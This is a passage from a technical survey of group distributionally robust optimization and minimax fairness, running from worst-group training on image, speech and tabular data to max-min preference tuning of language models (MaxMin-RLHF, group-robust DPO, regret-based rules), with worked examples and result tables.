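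With too little data, tuning for worst-group loss can lead to a higher worst-group loss than tuning for total loss. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) reports that this could happen with 260 training examples, but that tuning for worst-group loss worked as intended with 26,000. Having many groups causes similar trouble, because the lowest of many noisy accuracy estimates is probably low partly by chance. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) recommends averaging the three lowest group accuracies instead, which improved worst-group accuracy on test data once the groups were diverse enough.

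### Larger pretrained models

Group DRO's scores on the two image benchmarks have hardly changed since 2019. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) reports results for group DRO applied to CLIP, a family of models pretrained on images and their captions. It reached 90.8% and 88.3% with a large vision transformer, but only 75.1% and 84.1% with a CLIP version of ResNet-50.

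Ordinary training has caught up on Waterbirds. In *$A^2$*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) trained plain logistic regressions on features from DINOv2, a family of image models pretrained without labels. With the smallest DINOv2 model, worst-group accuracy was 72.7%, and balancing the groups with deep feature reweighting raised it to 90.4%. The largest model, with 1.1 billion parameters, reached 92.8% without balancing and 96.4% with it. As with the tabular data, better features produced much of the improvement in worst-group accuracy that the minimax objective was meant to produce.

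Large models can still rely on shortcuts. On one version of Spawrious, a harder benchmark with misleading backgrounds, the largest model reached only 52.4% with ordinary logistic regression and 73.9% with balancing. A high score on Waterbirds can also depend on the birds usually being in the centre of the picture. One method that learns which part of the image to focus on scored about 96% overall, but its worst-group accuracy fell by 18.2 points on images with the bird off-centre.

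*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses group DRO to decide which mathematics problems a language model's training should concentrate on. The groups are bins of problems that the model currently solves at similar rates, so a problem changes groups as the model improves. In Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts was 9% to 13% higher than with standard reinforcement learning. The paper uses the minimax game to schedule training, and its main result is a better overall score.

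Group DRO has worked less well in speech recognition. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, fine-tuned two large pretrained speech models on sets of six languages, treating each language as a group. Compared with their baseline, group DRO raised the error rate of the worst-recognised language in seven of 14 settings and the average error rate in all 14. In one setting, the error rate for Cantonese rose from 66.9% to 105.4% (it can exceed 100% because extra characters count as errors). The comparison is imperfect because the baseline, unlike group DRO, used batches of recordings with matched total length.

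Group DRO has trouble here because losses aren't comparable across languages. The connectionist temporal classification loss tends to be higher for longer recordings even when the transcript is just as accurate. Spanish had many long recordings, so group DRO gave it a large weight although it was among the best-recognised languages. Some languages also have more loss that no model could remove. A language whose loss stays high for either reason keeps gaining weight until the others have almost none, and in some runs nearly all the weight stayed on one language for long periods.

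Bartelds and colleagues match the total length of the recordings in each batch and change the weight update, multiplying qₖ by

exp(η × lossₖ / (qₖ + α))

where α is a positive constant. A group that already has a large weight now gains more slowly. If the losses stay fixed and no weight reaches zero, the weights settle where qₖ + α is proportional to the loss. For two languages with losses of 2 and 1 and α = 0.5, that gives weights of 5/6 and 1/6, whereas the original update would eventually put everything on the first language.

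The new method had a lower worst-language error rate than both the baseline and group DRO in all 14 settings, and in the best case it reduced the baseline's rate from 97.2% to 51.4%. It did this by giving up the pure minimax objective during training. Minimising the largest loss helps the worst-served group only if that group has the largest loss.

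## Text autocomplete: protecting groups nobody has labelled

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. A company that offers text prediction or speech recognition usually lacks these labels, because it doesn't ask users for their race or dialect and may not know in advance which differences matter. The method Hashimoto and colleagues proposed in 2018 needs only one number, the smallest share of the population that a protected group may make up.

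### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues had a second reason to protect small groups, which is that errors drive users away. In their model, a company retrains its system in rounds. Let λₖ be the expected number of users from group k and bₖ the number of newcomers in each round. A retention function ν gives the share of users who stay at a given level of risk, and it falls as the risk rises. Then

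next round's λₖ = λₖ × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

A group with a higher risk loses more users, so it makes up less of the next round's training data. Ordinary training then gives it less weight, its risk rises, and still more of its users leave. Hashimoto and colleagues call this disparity amplification.

A gap between groups can develop even when they start out equal. Suppose the system makes a single guess for all users at a number that is −1 for everyone in group 1 and 1 for everyone in group 2. The loss is squared error, the share of users who stay is exp(−loss), and both groups have the same number of newcomers. Ordinary training sets the guess to the average, which is 0 when the groups are the same size, so everybody has a loss of 1 and about 37% of each group stays.

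Now let group 2 become slightly larger by chance. If d is the difference in size and S is the total number of users, the guess moves to d/S. This lowers group 2's loss by about 2d/S and raises group 1's by the same amount. In the next round the difference is about

d/e + S × (1/e) × (2d/S) = 3d/e ≈ 1.10d

The first term is the difference that would remain if users in both groups stayed at the same rate, and the second comes from the change in retention. The gap grows by about 10% a round, doubling every seven rounds, until the guess is close to 1. Group 2 then has almost no loss, while Group 1 has a loss of nearly 4, so fewer than 2% of its users stay.

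An even split can be stable. If retention were exp(−2 × loss), the same calculation would give 0.68d, so the gap would shrink. This happens because so many users leave in each round that newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers from each group, make up most of the next one. With absolute error instead of squared error, no retention function makes an even split stable, because the best guess is the median, which jumps to the larger group's value as soon as the sizes differ.

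### A worst case over every large group

The remedy is to minimise the worst expected loss over all populations near the training data. For a population P and an alternative Q, let w be a case's frequency in Q divided by its frequency in P. The chi-squared distance between them is the average of (w − 1)² over P. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as Q concentrates on fewer cases. The method covers every Q within a radius r of P.

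If r is large enough, these populations include every hidden group above a given size. Suppose a group makes up a share α of P. No case can be more than 1/α times as common in the group as in P, so w lies between 0 and 1/α. Hashimoto and colleagues infer that (w − 1)² is at most (1/α − 1)² and use this upper bound as the radius. Any group with a share of at least α is then among these populations, so its risk can't exceed the worst expected loss across them.

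A direct calculation gives a smaller radius. The average of w over P is 1, because the probabilities in Q add up to 1, so

average of (w − 1)² = average of w² − 1 ≤ (1/α) × average of w − 1 = 1/α − 1

For α = 0.2 the radius is 4 instead of 16. A group that has no cases in common with the rest of the population needs the full radius of 4. For such a group, w is 5 for the fifth of the population inside it and 0 for everybody else, so (w − 1)² is 16 inside the group and 1 outside, and the distance is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1 = 4. The original argument gets a radius of 16 because it in effect uses the value 16 for everybody.

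Both radii give a valid guarantee, but the larger one makes the method more pessimistic. A radius of 16 covers groups as small as 1/17 of the population (about 6%), although the developer asked to protect only groups of at least 20%. For error rates, the worst expected loss is p + √(r × p × (1 − p)), capped at 1, where p is the average error and r is the radius. If a model is wrong about 5% of people, this limits any protected group's error to 49% with a radius of 4, but only to 92% with a radius of 16. Even 49% overstates the worst case, because if all the mistakes fell on one fifth of the population, that fifth would have an error of 25%.

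The pessimism comes from differences in loss within groups, since the worst population can consist of the high-loss members of every group. If instead everyone in a fifth of the population has a loss of 0.5 and everyone else has a loss of 0.1, both radii give exactly 0.5.

### Training with a threshold

Nobody has to search through all these populations. The worst expected loss has an equivalent form, called its dual, with one extra number η:

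the minimum over η of C × √(average of max(loss − η, 0)²) + η

For a fixed η, the developer can use ordinary gradient methods to train the model to minimise the average squared excess of the loss over η. Cases with a loss below η have no influence. With η = 0.5, a case with a loss of 1.0 gets five times the weight of a case with a loss of 0.6. If the loss is convex, a binary search finds the best η.

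For the distance defined above, C is √(1 + r), which equals 1/√α with the smaller radius. Hashimoto and colleagues give √(1 + 2(1/α − 1)²), which is correct for a version of the distance that includes a factor of one half. At α = 0.2 their formula gives 5.7, but the correct value is 4.1 for a radius of 16 and 2.2 for a radius of 4. The error makes the bound looser but still valid, and it matters little to a developer who tunes η directly.

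A low enough worst-case loss also stops the feedback loop. Suppose no group keeps more than 90% of its users in a round, and one group makes up 30% of newcomers and just over 20% of current users. The paper's stability result implies that this group's share stays above 20% if at least 85% of its users stay. Hashimoto and colleagues admit that this condition is hard to check in practice. In a simulated classification task, though, the robust method kept accuracy at about 80%, while under ordinary training accuracy on the minority fell rapidly after 300 rounds on most runs.

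### A thousand people retyping tweets

The autocomplete study used 366,361 tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English. Hashimoto and colleagues trained five pairs of models, with African-American English making up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the tweets. They trained one model in each pair the ordinary way and the other with the robust objective. All were bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it.

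They then recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker retyped ten unseen tweets in one of the dialects, using an on-screen keyboard with one model's suggestions, then filled in a survey. The study had 1,000 participants, 50 for each combination of model and dialect. The retention rate was the share who said they would use the suggestions for their own writing. Running a live service through many rounds of retraining would have cost too much, so the researchers interpolated between the five proportions and simulated how the numbers of users would change.

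For African-American English, the robust objective raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for the other dialect. Over the simulated rounds, these differences compounded into larger differences in the number of users.

This evidence is encouraging but indirect. The workers didn't necessarily speak the dialect they were typing, and nobody actually stayed or left. The satisfaction score came from asking how happy they were with the paid task as a whole. With 50 workers in each condition, a difference of 0.15 in retention is a little under two standard errors, although the interpolation pools several conditions. The workers' comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than with common words, so a lower training loss doesn't translate directly into satisfaction.

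Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions. In those areas, the cases with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

### Wrong labels look like hardship

A case with a wrong label also has a high loss, and the training program can't distinguish it from a person the model serves badly. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, showed this problem on 5,049 COMPAS training records, where DRO was less accurate than ordinary training and its accuracy fluctuated during training. They trained an ordinary model, dropped the 200 records with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining records, DRO was accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of those records' labels, ordinary training got slightly worse and DRO got much worse.

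The flipped labels are the more convincing half of the experiment, because the researchers knew which ones were wrong. The 1,000 dropped records belonged to the people the model predicted worst, and many of those records may have been accurate but described people who behaved unexpectedly. Dropping them could remove the people the method is supposed to help.

DORO, the method Zhai and colleagues propose, has the same ambiguity. At each step it ignores the small fraction of cases with the highest losses and applies the robust objective to the rest. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the chi-squared objective and for conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss of the worst-off fraction α of cases.

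| Data | Ordinary training | Chi-squared | Chi-squared with DORO | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 67.3% | 69.2% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 67.8% | 68.3% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

DORO improved both objectives on all three data sets, though the half-point gain for chi-squared on CelebA is well within the margin of error. On COMPAS it was barely ahead of ordinary training. As in the Waterbirds experiments, the researchers used group-labelled validation data to choose the models. They tried several ways to choose without group labels and found none satisfactory. The best values of α on CelebA were between 0.1 and 0.3, far above the smallest group's share of about 0.008, so the settings that worked best carried no guarantee for that group.

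### Why counting mistakes cancels the robustness

If a model is wrong about 5% of people, the worst-off fifth of the population contains all of its mistakes and has an error of 0.05/0.2 = 25%. The same reasoning works for any model that gives fixed answers, as Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, point out:

error of the worst-off fraction α = min(1, average error / α)

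The model with the lowest average error therefore also has the lowest error on the worst-off fraction, so ordinary training is already optimal. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, had proved a similar result for the f-divergences, a family of distances that includes chi-squared. Worst-case error and average error rank any two models the same way until the worst-case error reaches 1. The adversary can reweight each person separately, so it puts the weight on whoever the model gets wrong, and the worst-case error depends only on the number of mistakes, regardless of who suffers them.

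In practice, training minimizes log-loss instead of the number of mistakes, so the robust method and ordinary training can produce different models. But Hu and colleagues also prove that, in two-class problems, any stationary point of the robust method is a stationary point of ordinary training with some steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to large errors. A steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers and doesn't necessarily reduce its mistakes on a changed population.

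The objection is much weaker when the model predicts a quantity, because the training loss is then the same loss that matters in use. In a version of the absolute-error example with groups of 90% and 10%, ordinary training gives a prediction of about −1, the majority's value, while the robust method gives one close to 0.

There are two ways to make adversarial reweighting work for classification. The first, from Hu and colleagues, lets the adversary reweight only whole groups that the user has defined. They ran 12 comparisons on public data sets and measured the error under the worst reweighting of those groups. The restricted method had a lower error than ordinary training in 11 of them, and the unrestricted method in only two. However, the restricted method again requires group labels.

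Zhai and colleagues instead pick a model at random from a set for each prediction. If five models are each wrong about a different tenth of the population, any one of them used alone has an error of 100% on its worst-off tenth. Choosing among them at random keeps the average error at 10% but spreads the mistakes over half the population, so nobody's expected error is above 20%.

### An adversary that has to find a pattern

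Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, restrict the adversary without using group labels. Their adversary is itself a model. It reads each person's features and outcome and returns a score f between 0 and 1, and the person's weight in training becomes

1 + n × f / (sum of f over all n people)

The adversary learns to raise the weighted loss while the main model learns to lower it. The researchers found that a linear adversary worked best on their small data sets. A linear adversary can raise the weights in a whole region of the data where errors are common, but it can't single out mislabelled cases scattered at random.

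They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. They tuned every method in the table for overall AUC, without using group labels. The table gives the AUC of the worst-served group. LSAC is a set of law school records.

| Data | Ordinary training | Chi-squared DRO | Adversarial reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
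| LSAC | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

Adversarial reweighting beat DRO on all three data sets and ordinary training on all but COMPAS. Lahoti and colleagues blame the COMPAS result on noisy labels and on groups that are hard to detect. A linear model could infer a person's race from the features and outcomes 61% of the time on COMPAS and 90% of the time on Adult. But about 86% of the people in Adult are white, so guessing "white" every time would do nearly as well.

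Wrong labels harm this method too. When the researchers randomly flipped labels in Adult, with DRO's α set to 0.2, the two methods performed about equally until a fifth of the labels were wrong. Beyond that point, DRO's performance dropped sharply, probably because wrong labels could then fill the entire worst-off fifth.

### When the safest model is a coin flip

Martinez, Bertran and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness*, keep the powerful adversary but make it give everyone some weight. They first prove that any number of unknown groups can be reduced to two. If every group must have at least a share ρ of the population, with ρ at most one half, the highest possible group risk is that of the worst-served fraction ρ. The adversary gives each person a weight between a small positive minimum and 1, with an average of ρ, and gradually shifts weight towards people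 with high losses. Chi-squared DRO gives no weight to people whose loss is below η, so it may serve them worse than necessary. The positive minimum prevents this and puts the solution on the Pareto front.

They also found a limit that applies to all methods of this kind. Suppose the best possible classifier gets 15% of yes-or-no outcomes wrong. Out of 1,000 people, take the 150 it gets wrong and match each with someone who has the same record but the outcome the classifier predicted. Among these 300 people, the outcomes are evenly split for every record, so no model can do better than predict 50%. If ρ is 0.3 or less, the adversary can choose such a group, and the minimax model under log-loss or the Brier score predicts 50% for everybody. In general, with two outcomes, this happens when ρ is at most twice the lowest achievable error rate.

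The argument also applies to the chi-squared method, where the radius makes a large difference. With α = 0.2, the method is certain to end in a coin flip if the lowest achievable error is at least 10% for a radius of 4, or at least 3% for a radius of 16.

On the Adult dataset, the critical size is about 0.3. The table gives accuracy for white and Black people when each method samples its answer from its predicted probabilities.

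| Minimum group size | Adversarial reweighting | Chi-squared DRO | Blind Pareto Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 49.1% and 51.9% | 50.5% and 50.0% | 52.3% and 52.5% |
| 0.35 | 60.3% and 65.9% | 57.4% and 59.4% | 65.0% and 69.7% |
| 0.45 | 68.6% and 77.5% | 80.2% and 88.0% | 80.2% and 88.0% |

Blind Pareto Fairness did best at the two smaller minimum group sizes, but it only matched DRO at 45%, where the predictions become reasonably useful. Black people make up 9.6% of the data, so a guarantee for groups of at least 45% doesn't cover them.

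The group the algorithm protected was not obviously disadvantaged either. At a minimum group size of 0.15, high earners made up about half of the worst-off group, although they are less than a quarter of the data. Black people made up only 5.6% of the worst-off group. High earners are rare in Adult, so models tend to misclassify them, and an adversary that uses only losses will prioritise them.

### When the group labels are wrong

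Some developers have group labels but can't rely on them, for example because a program guessed people's race from photographs. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, for rules that equalise rates across groups. Their first result also applies to a ceiling on each group's error. If the recorded group is as large as the true one, but a fraction γ of the true members are recorded as belonging elsewhere, the true group's error can exceed the recorded group's by at most γ. When γ is 10%, a ceiling of 25% on the recorded group's error guarantees only that the true group's error is at most 35%.

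One of the two methods enforces the fairness rule for every population within γ of the recorded group. The other uses a small data set with both true and recorded labels to estimate how often one group is mistaken for another. It then enforces the rule for every assignment of people to groups that is consistent with those error rates.

Wang and colleagues tested both methods on Adult and on Taiwanese credit records after randomly reassigning between 10% and 50% of the group labels. Training that treated the recorded labels as correct broke the rule by more as the noise increased. Both robust methods satisfied the rule on average at every noise level, but they made more prediction errors than that training did. The second method generally made fewer errors than the first. Real labelling errors can be systematic. For instance, survey respondents may favour a socially acceptable answer, and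 only the second method can use knowledge of such a bias.

### Assessments from 2025

Later reviewers are cautious about protecting groups without labels. In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeat the objections that the "least advantaged" may be mostly misclassified cases and that DRO can focus on outliers. They report mixed evidence on whether improving the worst case also narrows the gaps between demographic groups. They also describe a successor to adversarial reweighting called Sure, which raises weights in a region only if its error rate is high enough to be statistically significant. This keeps training from responding to random fluctuations, but it offers no guarantee for any particular demographic group.

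The survey's formula for Rawlsian fairness minimises the variance of the groups' average utilities, so it is closer to equal-error fairness than to the minimax rule.

*Contextures* (2025), by one of DORO's developers, extends the lesson of the group DRO experiments to reweighting and DRO in general. According to the paper, these methods may not improve on ordinary training without strong regularisation, early stopping or a different loss.

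*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) addresses the outlier problem by using the Wasserstein distance. This measures how far cases would have to move to turn one population into another, whereas the chi-squared distance measures how much their weights would have to change. For linear models with suitable convex losses, the paper's algorithm works even if an adversary has replaced a fraction ε of the training data, with an error that grows in proportion to √ε. But the Wasserstein distance lacks the guarantee that made the chi-squared method attractive. A hidden group's members may have features very unlike everyone else's, so a fixed Wasserstein radius can leave the group out however large its share of the population.

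## Language models tuned for the least satisfied users

In most of the cases so far, the data included a correct answer, and the model's accuracy differed between groups. But chatbot users often disagree about what a good answer is. Since 2024, researchers have applied the minimax objective to this problem by replacing error with satisfaction, training models to raise the satisfaction of the least satisfied group.

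### Why one reward model follows the majority

Developers commonly tune a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labellers see two answers to a prompt and choose the one they prefer. These choices train a reward model, a predictor of which answer people prefer, which gives each answer a score r. Under the standard Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

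1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

Suppose group 1 supplies 80% of the labels and chooses answer 1 nine times out of ten, while group 2 supplies 20% and chooses answer 2 nine times out of ten. In the pooled data, answer 1 wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, so a reward model trained on that data would score it higher by ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. A reward model trained only on group 2's labels would score answer 2 higher by ln 9, or about 2.20.

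Tuning then widens the gap. It maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. This multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.25, the tuned model gives answer 1 about 98% of the time.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that an idealised reward model ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance that a random person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. With more than two answers, the winner can be a compromise, because this ranking favours answers that few people strongly object to, including bland ones.

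### MaxMin-RLHF: several reward models, one language model

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, measured the problem with users simulated by GPT-4. One group wanted answers that an elementary school pupil could understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted their choices with 66.8% and 70.4% accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy was 71.6% for that group and 42.0% for the second, which is worse than chance.

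Their remedy is to learn a separate reward model for each group and choose the language model π that solves

maximise over π the minimum over u of [average of rᵤ under π] − β × (divergence from the original model)

The program doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, but someone has to choose the number of groups. It works as follows:

1. Assign each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices.
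2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of its assigned users, and repeat both steps until the assignments settle.
3. Find the group with the lowest expected reward under the current language model.
4. Update the language model to raise that group's reward, then return to step 3.

Steps 3 and 4 follow the same pattern as the sampling method of Abernethy and colleagues.

The first test used GPT-2 to write film reviews for a simulated population in which 80% of users preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Tuning with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the two preferences don't conflict, so the same review can satisfy both groups.

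The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and three pairs of simulated groups with conflicting preferences. The clustering steps assigned all 60 training users correctly by the fourth iteration. GPT-4 then judged how often each tuned model's answers to 50 prompts beat the original model's.

| Training | Simple / PhD-level | Concise / informative | Friendly / unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
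| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| One reward model, groups 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF's lowest win rate is 8 to 12 points higher than that of the single reward model trained on lopsided data. But MaxMin-RLHF's training users were evenly divided, so the fairer comparison is with the middle row, where its lead is 1 to 6 points. With 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

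### Group Robust Preference Optimization: the country in the prompt

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, dispense with the reward model. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the labellers' choices directly. For each pair of answers, let h be the rise in the log-probability of the preferred answer since tuning began, minus the rise for the rejected one. The loss is

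−log(1 / (1 + exp(−βh)))

The loss falls as the model shifts probability towards the preferred answer. The method minimises the highest average loss of any group, using a version of the group DRO algorithm that corrects for group size. The method needs a group label for every choice.

It also puts the group's name in the prompt, so the model can answer differently for each group. This removes most of the conflict between groups that MaxMin-RLHF is meant to resolve. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, with known rewards and no restriction on the language model, the policy that maximises the average objective also maximises the worst group's. This is expected, since an unrestricted model can treat each group separately. The groups compete only because a real model has limited capacity and data.

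They tested the method on Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, using real survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. The preferred answer was the country's most popular option and the rejected one was another option picked at random, so the data did not reflect disagreement within a country. The baseline was IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, and the robust method used the same loss.

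Over five runs, the robust version had a lower worst-group loss, a higher worst-group accuracy and a smaller gap between countries. Ramesh and colleagues chart these results but don't state the size of the gains. The test sets held only a tenth of the questions, or about 31 for China. The two countries whose weights increased were the second and fifth groups. If the numbering follows the order above, these were Egypt and Japan, which had plenty of data, so a shortage of examples didn't cause their high loss.

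In simulations with two groups and 300 choices, the robust method helped most when one group was harder to learn. When the groups differed only in size, weighting each choice by the inverse of its group's size did almost as well. In some simulations, the robust version of IPO lowered the worst-group loss but picked worse answers for the worst-off group than plain IPO did.

### Small minorities and more groups

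MaxMin-RLHF trains each reward model on only one group's choices, so a small minority's reward model is unreliable. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that the minority approached parity with the majority only when its share reached about 20%. Their alternative learns features of the answers from all groups' choices and fits only a few weights per group. The table gives the minority's average score in two simulated tasks: film reviews by GPT-2 and worked mathematics problems by a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

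| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Max-min training with the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics, well above both methods. Sharing features helped the smallest minorities most, but on mathematics it did worse than separate reward models once the minority reached 15%. MaxMin-RLHF's score was lower at 5% than at 1%, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs.

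Finding the groups gets harder as their number grows. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applied MaxMin-RLHF's clustering procedure to 200 simulated personas. Two clusters recovered average preferences better than a single reward model, but performance declined with three or five. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis argue that labellers should compare three answers, because choices between two aren't enough to identify hidden types.

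### Can anyone tell who is least satisfied?

The most basic objection to max-min is that choices between answers reveal only differences in reward, not its level. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards rank answers the same way for every set of rewards that fits the data, a result that rules out max-min.

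In the two-answer example, if group 1's rewards are 2.2 and 0 and group 2's are 0 and 2.2, the max-min solution, ignoring the divergence penalty, gives each answer half the time. Adding 3 to both of group 1's rewards doesn't change the choices the formula predicts, but group 2 then has a lower expected reward than group 1 under any mixture, so the solution always gives answer 2. Subtracting 3 instead makes it always give answer 1. A trained reward model's scores do have some level, but that level is an accidental result of training unless the developer fixes a common zero point.

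Shirali and colleagues prefer the average reward, which such shifts do not affect. However, this average gives a small group little weight, and they show that nobody can learn it from anonymous choices either.

Group Robust Preference Optimization avoids the problem because its loss depends only on the difference in reward between two responses. But that loss measures how poorly the model predicts a group's choices, so it stays high for a group that chooses inconsistently. If a group splits 60 to 40 on every pair, its log-loss can't fall below 0.67, while the log-loss of a group that splits 95 to 5 can reach 0.20. The method may therefore give the most weight to the group with the weakest preferences.

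### When a few users decide for everyone

Shirali and colleagues use an example about summaries to show how much the choice of rule matters. Type A users love long summaries, type B users love short ones, and type C users slightly prefer medium ones. A type's regret here is the highest reward it could get minus the reward it gets.

| Summary length | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
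|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Short or long, with equal chance | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The max-min rule chooses medium summaries because nothing else gives type C any reward. It would do so even if C were one user in a thousand and had only weak preferences. A and B would each lose half of what they get from the mixture. When the types are equally common, a single reward model also favours medium summaries, because it is biased towards compromise.

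Minimising the largest regret selects the mixture of short and long instead. Chidambaram and colleagues use this rule. *BA-DPO* (2026) describes their method as training one language model for each hidden type, then picking one at random with the probabilities that minimise the largest regret. Regret also solves the problem of levels, because adding a constant to a group's rewards raises its best reward and its actual reward equally, which leaves its regret unchanged.

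Regret still depends on how strong people's preferences are. If C's reward for medium summaries were 10 instead of 1, the rule would choose medium about 73% of the time, however few people belonged to C. Bounding the rewards limits this effect. When every type's rewards run from 0 to 1, the rule chooses medium 40% of the time whether C's original reward was 1 or 10, but a mild preference then counts as much as an intense one.

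Labellers may also have a reason to exaggerate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a tuning method strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting preferences. Reward models estimate how strong a preference is from how consistently labellers choose one answer over another, so a group that agreed never to choose the other side's answer would appear to care more than it does.

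### Different answers for different users

If two equally large groups want opposite things, no rule for choosing a shared answer can satisfy both. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) give an example with two answers, where each group values its favourite at 1 and the other answer at 0. Any mixture of the two answers that is shared by both groups has an average value of 1/2, but a model given each user's group can provide everyone with a value of 1.

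MaxMin-RLHF's win rates above 50% for both the friendly and the unfriendly group are consistent with this. If the two groups had always preferred opposite answers, their win rates would have added up to 100%. They add up to 113%, so, ignoring ties, both groups must have preferred the tuned model's answer on at least an eighth of the prompts.

Brodkey and colleagues train one model that adapts to the groups a user belongs to, which may overlap. They assume utilities between 0 and 1 and compare each group with the best fixed mixture of answers for that group. Distortion is the value of that mixture divided by the value the group actually gets. With enough data, it is at most

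b(eᵇ + 1) / (2(eᵇ − 1))

for every group, where b measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. The limit is 1.08 for b = 1 and 2.07 for b = 4. It rises because very reliable choices reveal which answer people prefer but not by how much.

They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated choice per person for training. The worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that gives everyone the same mixture, so that group got about 93% of the value of its best fixed mixture instead of 78%. The method's guarantee is stronger than that of Ramesh and colleagues, which concerns only the largest training loss.

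Adapting to users requires information about them that predicts what they want. It may also be worse than using a single policy where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste, as Shirali and colleagues note.

### Evidence from real people

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) was an early project with real participants. It used a model with 70 billion parameters, much larger than those in the experiments above, to write consensus statements for small groups. The model generated 16 candidates and picked the one with the highest predicted average approval. The least satisfied members also agreed more with these statements than with the baselines', so maximising average approval can help dissenters when a compromise is available.

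Votes on deployed models show that groups disagree. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analysed LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. For the five most disputed pairs of models, groups reversed each other's preference 42% to 47% of the time, mostly because of differences between English and other languages. A mixture of existing models, chosen for robustness, raised the worst group's win rate on new votes, with a modest loss for the best-served groups. This method chooses among finished models, so the result doesn't show whether max-min tuning would do as well.

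Tuning models for the least satisfied users may first require better training data. PRISM, a data set of conversations and ratings, covers 1,500 people in 75 countries, but *PLURAL* (2026) describes it as heavily skewed towards the West and too small for training country-specific models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that standard tuning methods struggled to learn differences in cultural values from PRISM because the candidate answers were too alike for people's choices between them to reveal those differences.

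Little is known about how max-min tuning would affect the users of a deployed assistant. The experiments with it used small models and simulated users or survey answers, and none followed people over time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some of the links between these methods and social choice theory as "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

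## Income in North Dakota: measuring a group against its own best

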